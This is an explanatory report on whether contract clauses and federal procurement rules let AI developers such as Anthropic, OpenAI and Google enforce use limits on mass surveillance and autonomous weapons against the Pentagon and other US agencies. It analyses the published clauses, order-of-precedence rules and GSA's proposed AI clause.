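# Whether contract clauses can enforce AI developers' use restrictions on government buyers

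## How the US government buys AI and where use limits are written

A use limit is a contract term that bars the buyer of an AI system from using it in certain ways. The press often calls such terms red lines. AI developers, the companies that train models and sell access to them, set use limits for many kinds of customers, but the limits matter most when the customer is a government, which can use a general-purpose model for policing, espionage or war. The best-known American examples come from Anthropic, developer of the Claude models. It supplied the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision. The Pentagon wanted those terms removed, Anthropic refused, and the two went to court.

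Public argument about the case has mostly been about whether a company should set use limits for a government at all. A more practical question is whether anyone can find out and do something about it if the government breaks a limit after signing. The answer depends largely on which document contains the limit, because US agencies buy AI in several ways, each with different paperwork.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic unfolded over little more than a year. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On February 27, with Anthropic still refusing to accept that language, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was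 a supply chain risk, a finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from sensitive systems on national security grounds. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal hours later. In May the Pentagon named eight companies cleared for its classified networks, and Anthropic was not one of them. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic then lost in a federal appeals court on September 25 (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In October it asked all the judges of that court to revisit the 2-1 ruling (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

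### The documents that can hold a use limit

Use limits usually start in a usage policy, the developer's rules on permitted use, which customers accept as part of the terms of service. Anthropic had a looser version for military work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, this version allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

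A usage policy binds a customer only through a license, the agreement that grants the right to use the software. Whether the policy still applies when the customer is a federal agency depends on how the agency buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the main ways agencies buy AI in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* Most commonly, an agency buys a commercial product on commercial terms under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. The seller's usage policy is then the starting point, and an agency that wants broader rights has to negotiate for them and often pay extra. When an agency adds an AI feature such as Microsoft Copilot to office software it already licenses, the terms of the existing license normally prevail.

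Agencies can also order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of deals that the General Services Administration (GSA) has negotiated in advance. They inherit the terms GSA accepted in the master agreement and have little authority to change them. Executive agencies have been able to buy Claude this way since August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced a deal with Anthropic. The reseller Carahsoft posts a version of the terms that Anthropic adapted for federal buyers. Anthropic accepts in them, for example, that the Freedom of Information Act may require the release of material it considers confidential. Tillipman points out that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products, and that much of the commentary on the Anthropic dispute missed this.

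An agency that wants its own terms can negotiate a contract under Part 15 of the FAR, but the process is slow and agencies tend to avoid it for AI. FAR contracts include standard clauses that a software company may not expect. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope highlights the disputes clause, which requires a contractor to "proceed diligently" with the work while a dispute is pending. Commercial contracts seldom require that. His example is Project Maven, for which Google built software to label cars, buildings and people in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel, but management declined. The contract is not public, but Trope thinks Google probably had no right to cancel it. Google finished the work and did not seek the follow-on contracts.

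The July 2025 agreements are other transaction agreements, a flexible type of defense agreement outside the FAR, intended for research, prototypes and some production. Anthropic described its own as a two-year prototype agreement with a $200 million ceiling. The ceiling is a poor guide to the money committed, since HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists the same agreement at up to $1,999,998. An other transaction agreement has few terms beyond those the parties negotiate. It can include a developer's strict use limit, or the Pentagon can insist on unlimited use. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the law governing disputes under FAR contracts does not apply, so a developer that did not negotiate a dispute procedure may not have one.

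### From Anthropic to a military user

All of these documents are written as if the developer and the government deal with each other directly. Often, though, a prime contractor holds the government contract and builds the developer's model into its own product. The developer's terms are then in a subcontract or a commercial license between the two companies.

Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks in this way. Anthropic trains a version called Claude Gov for national security customers, and the Pentagon has used it through the platforms of Anthropic's partners since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. One partner, the data-analysis company Palantir, built Claude into its Maven Smart System, which the military runs. Officers using Maven during a campaign see Claude's output inside Palantir's software. In the war with Iran, that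 output included proposed targets, Tillipman notes, citing the Washington Post.

So the chain has at least two contracts, and the use limit is in the first. The partner platforms agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, but the conduct it forbids would occur under a partner's contract with the Pentagon. Unless that second contract repeats the limit, the Pentagon has promised Anthropic nothing through this route. If an agency used Maven to track Americans en masse, Anthropic would have to bring its complaint against Palantir, its own customer, for something a third party did. Tillipman writes more generally that rights and restrictions are spread over several layers of contract, each with its own remedies and bargaining power, and that a developer's direct agreement with the government may not settle how soldiers use the model.

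Anthropic also had a direct agreement from July 2025, and that fall it was negotiating to offer its model through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's in-house AI platform. One department can therefore get the same model under several sets of terms, and a limit in one set does not carry over to the others.

### The order to accept any lawful use

Hegseth's order would remove use limits from all these arrangements. It appears in a Department of War (2026) strategy memo that is mostly about speed. In the memo, Hegseth demanded the newest models within 30 days of their public release and set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not in statute. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into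 any department contract for AI services. Such language lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose, with no further limits from the developer. Tillipman reads "usage policy constraints" more broadly, as also covering technical safeguards such as a model's refusals and the filters around it.

The Pentagon had already told Anthropic during the GenAI.mil talks to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up all but two. The memo then made the demand a rule for every supplier.

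It is unclear how far the Pentagon has carried out that rule, but the negotiations have favored it. In February 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wanted Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to accept a principle he called "all lawful use cases" (Washington Technology, *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’*, 2026). The excerpts that OpenAI published from its agreement that month allow use "for all lawful purposes". The Department of War's May 1 press release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, covers SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all "for lawful operational use".

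A phrase in a press release is weak evidence of what eight contracts contain, though, and the contracts are mostly not public. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of documents from the July 2025 agreements, many of them heavily redacted, which reporters obtained through a lawsuit. Only OpenAI's documents included a deal for classified networks. In two of the documents, which bear on the technical side of Hegseth's order, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model that would refuse as few requests as possible. OpenAI and the Pentagon both said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft.

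The standard clause has not surfaced, and a law firm's note on LexBlog described the language as not yet public. On October 20, 2026, more than three months after the deadline, the Pentagon's contracting policy office sent out model wording for AI purchases. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that this wording implements a different instruction, Trump's order that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. The article does not mention lawful use. The Pentagon may well be circulating a clause internally. On the public record, it has obtained "lawful use" wording from its largest AI suppliers one deal at a time, and outsiders cannot tell whether smaller contracts, or a prime contractor's license with a developer, have changed too.

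Civilian agencies took a different approach. An early GSA draft would have given the government a license to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", but the agency dropped that grant in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The version it issued in the fall deals largely with data, accuracy and supplier vetting, according to Will's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). In national security contracting, the pressure grew. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* reports that Trump, in a memo known as NSPM-11, told national security agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memo's policies.

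### What enforcement takes

Suppose a developer does get a use limit into an agreement. Holding the government to it takes five things:

- words that bind the government itself, and that the government is not alone in interpreting
- a way to see a breach, possibly on a classified network
- someone with the authority to rule on whether a breach took place
- a remedy, such as money, a court order or a right to stop supplying
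- a party willing to use that remedy, whatever the government may do in return

If anything on the list is missing, the limit is only a declaration. A developer can't use its right to terminate if it never learns of the breach, and the district court found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the Pentagon used its model. Under a FAR contract, the first ruling on a claim comes from the contracting officer, who works for the agency accused of the breach. The developer can appeal, but relief is usually money and may come years after the contested use. A developer may also be unwilling to act, because a contractor that stops work in protest risks a bad entry in the performance records that agencies consult before their next award. Since February 2026, it also has to consider how the government treated Anthropic.

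Tillipman doubts that contract terms do much to enforce use limits. In her view, enforcement depends in practice on the technical controls a developer can maintain once its model is inside a government system. OpenAI bases its public defense of its deal on such controls. It runs the model on its own cloud behind a safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring around a model) and claims full discretion over that stack. A filter can block a forbidden request without a court ruling or damages, but the developer still needs a contract that stops the government from ordering the filter's removal. OpenAI has not published the terms that would settle whether the filter or the "all lawful purposes" clause prevails.

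### Why cybersecurity clauses are the comparison

Use limits on government buyers have little enforcement history. The closest experience comes from the security duties that the same department, the Pentagon, places on its suppliers, often in the same kinds of contract. It writes these duties into standard clauses, which it reorganized in February 2026 (Miles & Stockbridge, *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*). Contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information must meet the 110 requirements of a federal standard, NIST SP 800-171. For years the Pentagon relied mainly on self-attestation, a contractor's own statement that it complied. It then began to add outside assessments through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program, but a Department of War contracting memo (2026) refers to a July 13, 2026 decision to suspend the move to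 the program's second phase.

Like use limits, these clauses are promises about what one party does inside its own computer systems, where the other party cannot easily look. This is the similarity that matters most for enforcement. If defense contractors' self-attestations turned out to be unreliable, there is no obvious reason to trust a government agency more when it says it is keeping to a use limit.

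To enforce a use limit, however, the developer would have to police the government, whereas in cybersecurity the government polices its contractors. The government can demand a cybersecurity assessment before it awards a contract. It can also sue under the False Claims Act, which makes those who knowingly defraud the federal government pay three times its loss plus penalties. A developer has no inspectors to send into a military network, and no statute gives it triple damages when an agency's assurance proves false. The government can also change the work under a FAR contract or end the contract for convenience, even if the developer has not breached it.

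Unlike the Pentagon, which does not operate its contractors' networks, a developer that hosts its own model has the advantage of operating the system whose use it wants to limit. It could in principle monitor the system or switch it off. Anthropic did not have that advantage with Claude Gov, which ran on its partners' platforms.

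## What the published clauses forbid and who interprets them

None of the Pentagon's contracts with the large AI developers is public in full. Outsiders have a few paragraphs that OpenAI chose to publish, some sentences of Google's contract reported by the technology news site The Information, court records that describe Anthropic's terms, and redacted papers obtained by The Intercept. Some of the known clauses are free-standing prohibitions, which bar a use whether or not it is legal. Others are promises to obey laws and policies that already bind the government. A promise to obey the law may give a developer grounds to end a contract when the government acts illegally, but it forbids nothing new. To show a breach, the developer also has to win an argument about national security law.

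### Anthropic's two prohibitions

Anthropic deliberately made its prohibitions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare independent of what the law allows. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to "all lawful uses" because US law permits domestic surveillance. Anthropic believed AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not anticipated. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could yet perform reliably in that role.

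The public record has no definition of either limit, and "mass" surveillance could cover a thousand people or a hundred million. By the time Fortune (2026) covered the dispute, the Pentagon had said publicly that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or take humans out of targeting decisions. The magazine suggested that the two sides might define "surveillance" and "autonomous" differently.

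The drafts that the Pentagon and Anthropic exchanged in early 2026 show how much a small qualifier can matter. *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who relies partly on unnamed sources, reports that the Pentagon offered to keep the ability to override or disable the AI system "as appropriate". Anthropic's lawyers saw those two words as a loophole. The promise would lapse if the Pentagon decided that an off switch was inappropriate, perhaps because an enemy might find it. An Anthropic spokesperson complained to Fortune of "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will".

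Mowshowitz reports that the disagreement over surveillance narrowed to one activity, analyzing large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for this, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic was willing to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the main statute on spying for foreign intelligence inside the United States.

Anthropic also expected a say in what its limits meant. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, declared in court that Anthropic told him in December 2025 the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. But a company that grants exceptions to a rule also decides when the rule applies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected that power when he told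 Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "veto power" over his department.

### OpenAI's weapons clause and Directive 3000.09

OpenAI announces its limits as unconditionally as Anthropic does: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions. The contract language in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is weaker. It allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", and its limits on weapons and high-stakes decisions depend on existing rules. The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the clause on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only decisions that existing rules reserve for a human.

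The main rule on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the contract cites. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

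The directive does require several things:

- Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".
- The weapon must go through rigorous testing and a legal review.
- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding.

Each of these has limits. The directive does not define "appropriate", and human judgment over the use of force does not necessarily mean that a human chooses each target. A commander who sends a drone to attack vehicles in a certain valley has used judgment, even if the drone then picks the vehicles. Some weapons need no senior approval, including supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming fire. The deputy secretary can waive the approvals in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not cover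 cyber weapons.

OpenAI's clause therefore forbids very little. It applies where some rule "requires human control", but the directive requires human judgment, which is a looser standard. As the clause is published, the Pentagon could approve a fully autonomous weapon under its own directive and let an OpenAI model direct it. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, an essay by a former CIA lawyer, also concludes that the clause achieves next to nothing, because statutes, regulations and the Constitution bar so little in this area.

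OpenAI has replied that its models run only in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic did not accept this engineering argument. OpenAI's spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects a ban on using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". He did not mention the condition about human control. If an unpublished part of the contract has an unconditional ban, OpenAI could settle the matter by releasing that part.

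None of this applies to the more common military use of language models, which is to propose targets for a person to approve. Under the directive, a weapon that finds and ranks targets counts as semi-autonomous as long as an operator decides which of them to attack. Software that is not part of a weapon system is exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring much more of this work under the directive.

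### OpenAI's surveillance clauses

The surveillance language of February 28 is mostly a list of laws. When the Pentagon handles private information for intelligence activities, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment (the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches), the National Security Act, FISA, an executive order on intelligence, and Pentagon directives "requiring a defined foreign intelligence purpose". It may use the system for domestic law enforcement only where the Posse Comitatus Act (which restricts the use of soldiers as police) and other laws allow it.

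One sentence looks more like a prohibition. It rules out "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". But the word "unconstrained" greatly weakens the prohibition, because even a time limit or a supervisor's signature is a constraint. The phrase "these authorities" also refers back to the same list of laws.

After users and technology workers protested, OpenAI published two additional sentences on March 2. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws". Under the second, the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including by buying or using "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

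The mention of commercial data is the closest OpenAI's text comes to a free-standing prohibition. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whose comments Mowshowitz reprints, points out that intelligence agencies are currently allowed to search commercial databases for information on Americans. A ban on doing so with OpenAI's models would go beyond current law, and Carson welcomed it. Charlie Bullock, another lawyer Mowshowitz quotes, called the new language a significant improvement.

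How much of an improvement this is depends on the phrase "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman says can be read in two ways. It may only reinforce the ban, or it may limit the ban to surveillance that is already illegal. She leans toward the second reading, which leaves the matter to the Pentagon, because the rest of the published agreement defines its limits by reference to existing law.

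She is also worried about the word "intentionally". An analyst may ask a model about a foreign suspect and get back a lot about the Americans around him. If the ban covers only deliberate surveillance, this may not breach it. Intelligence law gives reason to take this worry seriously. Section 702 of FISA forbids the government from intentionally targeting Americans, but agencies still collect Americans' messages to and from foreign targets. In 2011 the court that oversees the program let the National Security Agency (NSA) search the collected material by Americans' phone numbers and email addresses.

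Carson then took the role of a hostile Pentagon lawyer to look for other ways around the clauses. FISA's definition of surveillance concerns intercepting communications, so he would argue that studying purchased records is not surveillance. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest ongoing activity, so they would not cover a single search. "The Department understands" is weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

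The argument from FISA's definition is the least convincing of his three. The March 2 text expressly covers commercially acquired information, and courts try to avoid readings that give a phrase no effect.

The former CIA lawyer also notes that the clause's phrase "U.S. persons and nationals" covers citizens and permanent residents but not undocumented immigrants or foreigners who are in the country temporarily. OpenAI says the Pentagon also promised not to use OpenAI's services in intelligence agencies "like the NSA" without a new agreement. OpenAI has not published the promise's wording, so it is unclear whether it covers an intelligence unit inside the Army.

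### Whether the contract fixes today's law in place

A promise to follow the law gives less protection if the party making it can change the law. OpenAI says its contract addresses this by referring to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so the Pentagon would have to meet the current standards even if the rules later change.

Those words come from OpenAI's commentary, not from the clauses it published. The clauses support the claim only where they cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests that the parties meant that version. But the sentence with the date covers only verification and testing. The sentence about human control refers to whatever law or policy "requires" and gives no date.

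The years attached to the surveillance laws, 1947 and 1978, are when Congress passed them. Congress has amended both laws many times since, and nobody thinks the contract revives the original texts. "Applicable" laws and directives would normally be those in force when the Pentagon acts. Mowshowitz found that almost every lawyer who commented rejected OpenAI's claim, though he saw a case for it on the directive. Tillipman is more cautious because a clause elsewhere in the contract could fix the date for every reference, although OpenAI has not shown such a clause.

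The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. If a new version relaxes the testing rules, OpenAI can argue that the 2023 rules still apply to its models. It would have a much weaker argument that the 2023 rules on human control still apply.

Even a complete freeze of the rules would not meet Anthropic's objection on surveillance, because the analysis the company refused to support is legal today. The government could still reinterpret the rules without changing their text.

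### Google and the other suppliers

Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. The details are classified, but The Information reported some of the wording. One sentence covers both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets. In it, the parties agree that the system is "not intended for" either purpose, and that nobody should use it that way "without appropriate human oversight and control". eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the full sentence.

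Unlike OpenAI's weapons clause, this one does not depend on what existing rules require, and it extends to the choice of targets. However, its wording is weak because "not intended for" describes a purpose, while contract drafters normally write "shall not" to forbid something. The ending is a bigger problem because, if "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies to surveillance as well as weapons, the clause allows the Pentagon to conduct domestic mass surveillance with such oversight and control.

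The agreement also gives Google no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions and requires it to help change its safety settings when the government asks, Tom's Hardware reported. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the terms "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). A Google spokesperson repeated the contract's qualifier, saying that the company remained committed to the consensus against both uses without appropriate human oversight, The Decoder reported.

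No use limit is public for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle or Reflection. The only public wording is the Pentagon's phrase "lawful operational use". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he assumed xAI would effectively offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted, but he was guessing about a competitor.

The documents released to The Intercept add little. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27 amendment. The xAI and Google documents have no such section, but they do not cover classified networks. It is also uncertain which OpenAI text is final. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the disputed draft was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and then promised the correct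 document without giving a date.

### Who interprets the words

Tillipman thinks the main difference between Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions in its own terms and the power to enforce them. OpenAI accepted limits that refer to laws the Pentagon's lawyers interpret every day and to policies the Pentagon writes itself. She argues that when the Pentagon acts, it is the first and often the only interpreter.

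The standard for a breach also favors the government. According to the former CIA lawyer, a buyer that has promised to use a product only for lawful purposes does not break that promise by doing something only arguably illegal. Courts have decided few national security cases, so the legality of many activities is arguable. Government lawyers have also won surprising interpretations of statutes in secret. For example, one statute let the FBI demand records "relevant" to an investigation, and the surveillance court accepted that this covered the phone records of almost everyone in the country.

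OpenAI answers that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and that the contract makes this explicit. It also relies on its filters and its right to terminate the contract. Mowshowitz thinks the filters give OpenAI real power over interpretation, because the company that builds a filter decides what it blocks. Altman has been less clear. He told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions", but he has also said that OpenAI would refuse unconstitutional orders even if the Pentagon considered them legal.

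The biggest unknown is how the Pentagon reads the March 2 language. Days earlier, it had let the talks with Anthropic fail, reportedly over the right to analyze bulk data on Americans. It then agreed with OpenAI on a sentence that seems to give up that right. This puzzled Bullock, who wondered whether the Pentagon's real quarrel was with Anthropic's leadership. Another possibility is that the Pentagon's lawyers read the sentence as narrowly as Carson feared.

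### An example: listing the people at a protest

Suppose a Pentagon office buys phone-location records in bulk from a data broker and has a model list the people who attended a protest in an American city. The model finds the phones that were at the protest, traces each one to the address where it is kept overnight, and matches the addresses to names. Suppose also that the purchase and the analysis are legal, as Carson believes such work generally is.

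| Terms | Is the list a breach? | Who decides at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limit | Probably, if one protest counts as "mass" surveillance | Anthropic claims the right to interpret its policy, but cannot see the use |
| OpenAI, February 28 | Only if it breaks an existing law or Pentagon rule | The Pentagon |
| OpenAI, with the March 2 additions | Probably, though the Pentagon has counterarguments | The Pentagon first; OpenAI can act on its own reading if it finds out |
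| Google, as reported | Probably not, if an official oversees the work | The Pentagon |
| xAI, Microsoft and the others | Not under "lawful operational use" | The Pentagon |

No published definition settles whether this search counts as "mass" surveillance. Anthropic would point out that the office produced the list by searching the movements of a whole city, the kind of data Anthropic refused to have Claude analyze. The Pentagon could reply that a few thousand people at one event are not a mass.

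Under OpenAI's February text, the best argument for a breach is that the work must have a foreign intelligence purpose, which a domestic protest seldom provides. But that requirement covers only "intelligence activities". An office might avoid it by describing the job as protecting a nearby base, or by alleging that the protest had foreign funding. If the office gave the list to the police, the sentence on law enforcement would apply, but it makes an exception for whatever the law permits. A president who invoked the Insurrection Act could widen that exception considerably.

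The March 2 additions give OpenAI a good case against the office, which asked for the names on purpose, mostly those of Americans, using data from a broker. Carson's imaginary lawyer would answer that one search is neither tracking nor monitoring, and he gives a nearly identical example of searching for who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone near a certain street on a certain day. That defense is weaker here, because the model has to follow each phone home to find out whose it is. The office would have a stronger defense if it asked only for foreign visitors in the crowd, because the clause does not protect them and the office could claim that any American names in the results were incidental.

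Google's terms would do little to prevent this. Having an officer review the list before anyone used it could count as "appropriate human oversight". Google could object, but it has agreed that it cannot veto a lawful decision.

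## When procurement rules override a developer's terms

A federal agency that buys an AI product might not have to follow the developer's usage policy, even though an ordinary customer who accepts the policy does. Federal contracts rank their documents in order of precedence, and some government clauses rank above the developer's policy. Other standard clauses rewrite parts of the policy. An agency that gets the model inside another company's product may never have accepted the policy.

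### The commercial license as the default

The rules favor the developer by default. FAR 12.212, on commercial software, requires agencies to accept the license the seller customarily offers the public if it is consistent with federal law and meets the government's needs. The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR has nearly the same rule, DFARS 227.7202, and adds that the government receives only the rights in the license and has to negotiate for more. If a developer's standard license bans mass surveillance, the ban therefore carries over into the sale unless one of the exceptions applies.

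The exception for federal law seldom affects use limits. It mostly applies to terms about money and courts, such as a promise to cover the seller's legal costs, which could commit funds that Congress never approved. The exception for the government's needs is a bigger threat to use limits. McCarter & English's *Flag On The Field* points out that Hegseth's strategy memo defines "Responsible AI" partly as freedom from usage policy constraints. A contracting officer who follows the memo can easily conclude that a license with a use limit does not meet the Pentagon's needs. But this only gives the officer a reason to negotiate or buy elsewhere, and does not remove the limit from a license the Pentagon has already accepted.

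The software rules may not cover every AI product, because commercial AI services may not all count as commercial software, as Tillipman (2026) notes in *The GSA’s Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*. Even when they do not, the FAR steers agencies toward customary commercial terms. Agencies can generally add terms inconsistent with those only if a statute requires it or they obtain a waiver.

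She wrote this in March 2026, when agencies were already using the rewritten FAR, so the commercial default appears to have survived the overhaul. The rewrite is still provisional because agencies adopted it through deviations, which apply in place of the published text until a formal rule replaces it. The FAR Council proposed the first four formal rules on June 23, according to Redstone GCI's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Changes Are Out for Public Comments* (2026).

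### The order of precedence

A federal contract can contain dozens of documents that contradict each other, so it includes a ranking of them to settle conflicts. GSA uses its own ranking for commercial purchases. The current version is in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, a memo by the agency's senior procurement executive (Koses, 2026), and became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026.

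The schedule, which lists what the government is buying, comes first in the order of precedence. Selected government terms, including those on disputes and supplier agreements, come second. The supplier's license comes third, ahead of the remaining standard terms, the attachments and the specification.

This ranking is slightly better for developers than the one it replaced. The January 2023 text in GSA's *552.212-4 Contract Terms and Conditions* (2026) ranked the license fourth, behind a clause that implements statutes and executive orders. GSA had considered a different order, but in its rule in the Federal Register (2018) it moved license agreements back to fourth place and made clear that its list of unenforceable terms outranks the license.

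The developer's license ranks third, above the specification. If the specification calls for software that can analyze phone-location records in bulk and the license forbids this, the license prevails. A contracting officer who wants the opposite result has to put the requirement in the schedule, which outranks the license. If no higher-ranking document contradicts the license's limit, the ranking does not affect it.

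### What GSA rewrites in a supplier's terms

GSA calls a seller's standard terms a commercial supplier agreement. Paragraph (w) of its clause 552.212-4, which became paragraph (v) in October, automatically becomes part of every such agreement and overrides any conflicting terms. It deletes terms that would subject the government to state law or send disputes to a court the seller chooses. It also rules out automatic renewals and, in most cases, binding arbitration. EPA adopted a similar approach for its own purchases, reasoning that the law generally determines in advance how negotiations over such terms will end.

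GSA's paragraph does not delete limits on use, but it makes them harder to update and enforce. After the award, a supplier cannot make a material change to its terms on its own, and any change to the government's rights or obligations counts as material. If a developer discovers a new form of misuse and bans it in the policy on its website, the ban does not apply to an existing GSA contract until the agency agrees to it in a signed modification.

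Under the harshest provision, a supplier that believes the agency has broken the agreement must pursue a legal claim "while continuing performance". It may not "unilaterally revoke, terminate or suspend" rights it has granted, except as the contract allows. A developer that caught an agency using its model for mass surveillance would have to keep supplying the model while it pursued its claim.

GSA kept this duty in the October text almost word for word. A parallel clause, 552.232-78, imposes it on purchases outside the commercial rules, including negotiated contracts under FAR Part 15. This goes further than the disputes clause Trope described because GSA writes the duty into the developer's own license.

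Under this wording, a developer can negotiate an express right to suspend service, because the ban has an exception for whatever the contract allows. It can also argue that it never granted a right to conduct mass surveillance, so blocking that use doesn't revoke any right. This argument would help a developer that can filter out one kind of request, but it would do little for one that can only switch off the whole service, because the license permits most of the uses the agency would lose.

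### GSA's AI clause

In March 2026, GSA proposed a clause that would have overridden use limits directly. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) combined three provisions:

- The clause counted as part of the schedule, the highest-ranking document, and prevailed over any conflicting policy of the contractor or of a company that supplied it with AI.
- The government received an irrevocable license to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" for as long as the contract lasted.
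- The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies".

The first two provisions would have stopped a usage policy from limiting what an agency could lawfully do. The ban on refusals targeted the technical controls. If a civilian agency had asked for the list of protesters described earlier, and the law had allowed it, a filter that blocked the request because of the developer's policy would have breached the contract.

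The ban did not require retraining a model or altering its weights, the numbers that training produces, so it seemed to target the filters and instructions around the model. Tillipman points out that the model is hard to separate from these filters and instructions, because some refusals come from training and others from the filters. A developer might have removed a filter to comply and found that the model still refused.

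She also saw a conflict within the clause, which prohibited discretionary refusals but required truthful answers. Developers often block questions on subjects such as medicine or law because they expect the model to give confident wrong answers. The clause did not settle who would bear the loss if a developer removed such a safeguard and an agency relied on a false answer. The law firm Baker Botts raised a similar conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have safeguards that GSA's draft might have prohibited.

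Under the draft, an agency and a contractor could agree to revise the license and the ban on refusals when the agency placed an order. This exception matters for use limits, but Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms. She thought the best defense of the draft was that agencies lack the skill to negotiate their own protections and so need a strong default. But she wanted the government to build that skill and to keep the draft's rules on data, testing and switching suppliers.

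GSA had planned to add the clause to its Schedule contracts through a periodic update. Baker Botts reported that companies would have had 60 days to accept it or lose access to the Schedule, and that the clause would have reversed a decade of GSA efforts to accommodate commercial software terms. On March 19, after industry asked for more time, GSA left the clause out of the coming update and extended the comment period to April 3, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

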